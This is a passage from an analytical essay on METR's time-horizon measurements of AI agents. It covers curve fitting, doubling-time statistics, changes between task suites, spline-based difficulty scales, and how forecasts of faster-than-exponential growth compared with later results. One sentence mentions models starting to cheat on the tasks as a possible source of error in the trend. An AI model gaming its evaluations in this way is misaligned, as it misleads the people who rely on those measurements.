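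The estimate of a 99% horizon depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. Based on the 50% and 80% horizons that METR reports for Opus 4.6, its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds with the standard logistic curve, about 11 seconds with the version that has a 99.5% ceiling, and about two minutes with the shared slope. These curves predict held-out results about equally well, and their 50% horizons differ by less than half, but their 99% horizons differ elevenfold.

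Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths to measure a 99% horizon directly, which is more than TH1.1 has in total. That number makes statistical sense because a model that fails 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tasks, if they were independent. A perfect score would therefore be good evidence of a failure rate below 1%. On 30 tasks, the same model would get a perfect score about 74% of the time.

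Measuring a 99% horizon would also require almost flawless tasks. If 2% of them had broken scoring programs or impossible instructions, no model could exceed 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. TH1.1 could tolerate that rate of flaws when measuring the 50% horizon. On its *Task-Completion Time Horizons* page, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. But both trends come from the same two-parameter curve, so their agreement is weak evidence about a part of the curve that nobody has measured.

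Some work is worth automating only at very high success rates. Kwa suggests that tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to check may need rates of 98% or more. A company with thousands of similar short jobs could measure such rates on its own work far more easily than METR could across a whole suite, because the company's test would need to cover only one kind of job.

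## How far the line across models can be trusted

A single horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the doubling time is usually known much better than that. The slope of the fitted line depends only on how far each model lies from the average:

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x is a model's release date, y is the base-2 logarithm of its horizon, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages across models. If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, every y and their average ȳ are too low by 1.2 doublings, so the differences y − ȳ and the slope stay the same.

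Errors that vary from model to model don't cancel like this, but a long period dilutes them. If they are independent with a standard deviation of s doublings, the standard error of the slope is

s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

If the 95% interval for each model's horizon extends a factor of two in each direction, s is about 0.51. With 12 models spread evenly over six years, the interval for a doubling time of seven months would then be about 6.4 to 7.7 months. With six models spread over one year, the interval for a doubling time of four months would be 2.9 to 6.6 months. Each horizon is equally noisy in both cases, but the six models cover too little time to estimate the doubling time as precisely.

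METR's interval for the trend since 2019 is 162 to 223 days around an estimate of 196, which is wider than this formula suggests. METR calculates the interval by redrawing the tasks, and a redraw can move neighbouring models together. If a redraw happens to leave out the hardest long tasks, for example, the time horizons of all the recent models rise while GPT-4's stays the same.

### Errors that tilt the line

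An error changes the slope of the line if it grows with task length or release date. Selection that is stronger on longer tasks has this effect, and so does noise in the human times for the longest tasks. METR's noise correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 0.65 doublings and hardly changes those of models before Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.6 were the last of the six models in the one-year example, the correction would lower the slope by almost half a doubling a year, from three doublings a year. If it were the last of 12 models over six years, the correction would lower the slope by less than 0.05 doublings a year.

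Other errors change over time, for example if models start to cheat more or less often. The delay between finishing a model and releasing it could also matter, because METR plots models by release date. If companies cut that delay from six months to two over two years, they would release 28 months of progress in 24 months, and the line would be 17% too steep.

### Doubling times by suite and period

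METR published these doubling times in January 2026, when it introduced TH1.1. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals where METR reported them.

| Models released since | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days, with the earliest models taken from TH1 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. The 131-day figure for the trend since 2023 is about 4.3 months. For the latest trend, which covers TH1.1 and TH2, Faisal reports 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

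These fits include only models that were state of the art at release, which were 17 of the 33 models measured in TH1 and 11 of the 14 in TH1.1. Choosing record holders favours models whose measured horizon was high by chance. This mostly raises the whole line, but it also makes the line steeper if METR tests more close rivals in later years. With independent errors of the size used above, the highest measurement among five equally good models would overstate the true horizon by about 0.3 doublings more than the highest among two, which is small compared with the eight or so doublings since 2023. Some strong models have no published horizon. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among them and warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record.

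The TH1.1 trend reuses the TH1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Its doubling time since 2019 is almost the same as on TH1, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well. Results for the models measured on both suites show why.

| Model | Horizon in TH1 | Horizon in TH1.1 | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −1.2 |
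| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +0.1 |

Older models have shorter estimated time horizons in TH1.1 than in TH1, and newer models have longer ones, which makes the trend since 2023 steeper. On the TH1 figures, horizons doubled every 6.7 months from GPT-2 to the first GPT-4, and every 5.6 months from there to Opus 4.5. On the TH1.1 figures, the doubling times for the same two periods were 7.3 and 5.0 months. Almost all of this difference between the suites comes from GPT-4. It ends the first period and starts the second, so lowering its estimate slows growth in the first and speeds it up in the second. Its confidence interval in TH1.1 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, so the size of the speed-up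 since 2023 depends a good deal on one poorly measured model.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch seems to have had little effect. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57. The steeper trend therefore comes mainly from the new tasks, which METR chose without a rigid rule. The new doubling time since 2023 falls inside the old interval, but METR points out that this is weak reassurance. The interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

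The join between TH1.1 and TH2 is riskier, because most human times in TH2 are estimates. If those estimates were twice too long, the horizon of every model measured mainly on the new long tasks would be one doubling too high, while the horizons of models before the join would not change. In a two-year fit with the join in the middle, this step would add 0.75 doublings a year to the fitted trend, so a true doubling time of 4.6 months would appear as 3.6 months. Testing many older models on both suites would reveal such a step, provided those models can complete enough TH2 tasks to have a measurable horizon there.

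### Moving the start date

In both suites, the trend is faster when the fit starts later. Progress may really have sped up, but a later start also leaves fewer models and a shorter period. METR's original study noted a possible speed-up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points drove that estimate. Greenblatt, writing in August 2025, put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's fit to models released since 2024 gives 109 days on the same suite, shorter than either of Greenblatt's figures. Over periods this short, the result depends heavily on which models come first and last.

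The case for some speed-up is still fairly good. On TH1.1, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 has an upper end of 161 days, well below the 196-day doubling time of the trend since 2019, and later models have kept up the faster pace. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on TH1.1. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours. That is 2.9 doublings, or one every 4.1 months at most. But if Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the top of its interval, about 12 hours, there were only 1.7 doublings, and the doubling time could have been as long as seven months.

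It is much less clear whether growth sped up again in 2026. The newest doubling time, 3.6 months, is shorter than the 4.3 months estimated since 2023 but longer than the 2.9 months estimated since 2024. A writer could therefore report acceleration or slowdown from the same models by choosing which older figure to compare it with. The 2.9-month figure also predates METR's regularization fix of March 2026, which lowered recent horizons.

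### Equal doublings and equal progress

A doubling time treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 AI models and the 228 tasks in TH1.1. They gave each AI model an ability, α, and each task a difficulty, θ, so that

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ

where p is the chance of success and β is the same for every model. A task's difficulty is a function f of the logarithm of its human time, plus one adjustment for its task family and another for the task itself. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve that can be steep in one range and shallow in another. It may not fall, so longer tasks can't be easier on average. METR's curve with a shared slope corresponds to making f a straight line.

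METR had tried splines before, but they didn't improve its predictions. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR gave each model its own spline, whereas they use one shape for all 26 models. They also account for the similarity between a model's repeated attempts at the same task. If those attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so a sixth or an eighth attempt adds little information.

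Their curves predicted results for left-out task families better than the shared-slope curve did, by all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's published 95% intervals. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes does not conflict with *BRIDGE* (2026), which also estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from models' results and found that a straight line in the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation. METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, a range of almost 17 doublings, so a straight line can still fit well overall with a flat stretch of about four doublings.

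The flat stretch affects growth rates read off the chart because a model's horizon is the human time t at which f(log₂ t) equals α/β. Where f is flat, a small gain in ability moves the horizon a long way. As an illustration, if difficulty rises by a quarter of a unit per doubling of task length inside the flat stretch and by one unit outside it, going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon, inside the stretch, takes 0.83 units of ability, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 3.3. Models that gained two units of ability every year would take 5 months to make the first jump and 20 months to make the second. Their horizon would double every month and a half during the first jump and every six months during the second, even though ability grew at a constant rate.

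A speed-up since 2023 could be an artefact of this kind, because GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and later models had to cross the flat stretch. METR's chart largely avoids this problem because its fitted curves are straight where the real relationship bends, so the flat stretch doesn't inflate its horizons. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's published horizons, the two were almost identical (R² of 0.996), a closer match than their own horizon estimates gave. METR's chart is therefore very nearly a chart of ability, with the axis labelled in hours. Those labels are doubtful between 2 and 30 minutes, but a steeper line still means that ability on these tasks grew faster.

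The flat stretch also can't explain growth since early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about an hour. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself. They point out that release dates are not used to estimate horizons, so the method does not force the points onto a line.

### Changing the human times and the definition

METR measures every model's time horizon by how long tasks take humans, so errors in those times could change the slope of the trend line. But when ErnestScribbler varied the times in different ways, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

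The only bias ErnestScribbler could not test for is that stronger people may have timed the harder tasks, but its possible effect can be roughly estimated. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose by 6.5 doublings on TH1.1. If the people who timed five-hour tasks were one and a half times as fast as those who timed the shortest ones, the true rise would be 7.1 doublings, and the doubling time would be 120 days instead of 131. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

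Redefining the horizon changes the slope far more than any of these corrections. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than METR's human baseliners, who also fail more often on longer tasks. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period.

The difference is mostly geometry. Write h and β for the model's horizon and slope, and H and B for the corresponding human values. The two success curves cross at the length t where β(log h − log t) = B(log H − log t), which gives

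log t = (β log h − B log H)/(β − B)

Each doubling of h therefore moves the crossing point by β/(β − B) doublings. If human success falls with task length 72% as steeply as the model's, that factor is 3.6, about the ratio between the two published doubling times. As B approaches β, the crossing point grows without bound, even if the model improves at a steady pace. It is reasonable to ask when models become more reliable than people at every length, but the answer from this measure depends on how often baseliners failed, and they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

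### Exponential or faster than exponential

In its 2025 study, METR found that an exponential fitted the trend much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would eventually level off, because horizons have shown no sign of slowing and the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential. Tiny changes in the data would greatly change the ceiling a logistic curve predicts.

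That comparison included only models released by March 2025, before most of the evidence for a speed-up, and the only alternative it tested was a curve that bends sharply. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data fit both exponential and faster growth, and a simple calculation supports this. If each doubling since early 2019 had taken 5% less time than the one before, the doubling time would have fallen from about 8.2 months to 4.6 by the twelfth doubling. This curve would still stay within a factor of about 1.5 of the best straight line, which is less than the usual error in a single horizon estimate.

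The choice between these shapes hardly changes the description of the past, but long forecasts depend mostly on it. The AI Futures Model, from the group that published *AI 2027*, extrapolates METR's time horizons to the length at which its forecasters think AI could take over all of a company's coding. Under its main settings, each doubling is easier than the last. One argument for this is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. Another is that someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one.

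If the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction d less than the one before, n doublings take

D × (1 − (1 − d)^n)/d months

The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The table is a simplification because the AI Futures Model uses the inputs to AI progress as well as calendar time.

| Each doubling takes | Months to three working years | Months to 100 working years | Months to an infinite horizon |
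|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | 26 | 44 | Never |
| 5% less | 22 | 34 | 72 |
| 10% less | 19 | 26 | 36 |
| 15% less | 17 | 21 | 24 |

Forecasters disagree widely about how long a time horizon full automation would require. On an exponential trend, requiring 100 years instead of three pushes the forecast date back by 18 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the delay is seven months. Assuming faster growth brings the date forward and makes it look less sensitive to the required horizon, which nobody knows. METR's data only loosely constrain how quickly doubling times shrink, so a forecast that assumes they do rests largely on the argument that successive doublings get easier.

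Another reason to expect faster growth is that AI now does part of the research at AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR measured this with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and judged that AI caused most of the acceleration.

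*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much research labour must speed up for AI progress to double its pace. Progress depends on computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's final estimate, which is very uncertain, is about tenfold. The acceleration could compound if better AI keeps speeding up the labour, but the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace.

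METR's horizons don't yet show such a jump. If the 4.3-month doubling time since 2023 had halved, the frontier would have risen from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to about 250 hours in a year. The figure reported for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours. The comparison is loose, because GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI and horizons need not grow twice as fast when the index does. Still, without horizon data, the Anthropic finding can't prove that the horizon trend has accelerated.

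### Forecasts and later measurements

Several people have published extrapolations that can be checked against later models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) predicted that agents would handle a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for two to four more years. *AI 2027* assumed faster-than-exponential growth. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40, but revised the forecast in March.

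| Forecast | Prediction | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Week-long tasks between 2027 and 2029 | About a working week by November 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 | About 70 minutes in February 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November 2026 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November 2026 |

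Horizons grew faster than METR forecast on the kind of task it measures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time of the forecast, had a horizon of 59 minutes, which is 5.3 doublings short of 40 hours. At seven months each, those doublings would have lasted until spring 2028, but they took about 20 months. METR was also fairly confident that the rate would be between one and four doublings a year, and the actual rate of about 3.2 is within that range. This does not establish whether agents can now do "a wide range of week-long tasks", because the forecast was about generalist agents and the measurement is a 50% success rate on METR's suite.

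The *AI 2027* line was too steep for 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes when the model came out, and a commenter there called this strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential model. GPT-5 was more than three doublings short of the four hours the line showed for the end of the year, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was still almost two doublings short. This counts against that particular curve, but a gentler one, in which each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, would have passed the same test.

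Cotra's January forecast started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend of a little less than two doublings a year implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised the median to 24 in case growth had sped up. The reported 40 hours is at the top of the January range, with more than a month of the year left. The doubling time since 2023, 4.3 months, would have given about 37 hours for December, much closer to the reported figure.

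Cotra made the March revision in response to Opus 4.6, which METR had put at about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. METR's noise correction lowers the Opus 4.6 figure to 7.6 hours, which lengthens the doubling time to about four months. Cotra also cited large programs that agents had built elsewhere. A horizon of 100 hours is 1.3 doublings above 40, or nearly five months of growth at the reported rate. Models newer than GPT-6 Astra could still reach 100 hours by the end of December, but the trend alone does not predict that they will.

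These results favour extrapolating the trend of the last two or three years over extrapolating the trend since 2019 or the steepest curves. But they are weak evidence for a general rule, because all four forecasts cover the same short series of models.

### Tasks of a month or more

The next milestone on METR's chart is a month of work, or 167 hours, about two doublings beyond 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get from 40 hours to 167 in a little over seven months. This assumes that difficulty keeps rising with the logarithm of human time beyond the range of TH1.1, whose longest tasks take about 30 hours. The wait would be about 15 months if each further doubling of length required twice the gain in ability that earlier doublings did, and less than four months if it required half.

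Cotra gives a reason to expect the easier case. Long software projects divide so easily that most may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. The horizon would then rise sharply, as it does across the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written tickets don't capture.

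Month-long tasks could plausibly be harder for models than the shorter tasks suggest, because a month of work usually involves other people and the tasks in TH1.1 don't. If METR includes other people in month-long tasks, those tasks will require skills that the shorter ones don't test, and success rates could fall more steeply as tasks get longer. Leaving them out would make the tasks unrepresentative of most month-long work.

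METR's rule that a long task can't be a bundle of independent pieces further narrows the choice of long tasks. Cotra's best candidate for a true year-long task is a mathematician's work on a single hard conjecture. A suite extended to such lengths would contain more work of that sort and less ordinary software development, so the kind of work would change as the tasks got longer.

Nguyen and Fithian's method could reveal a bend in the scale, but it would need enough tasks of these lengths to include many that some models solve and others fail, and at first only the newest few models would solve any. It would also need accurate data on how long the tasks take humans. Where METR has only estimates, a bend could reflect how experts guess the length of a month-long project rather than how hard the project is for AI.
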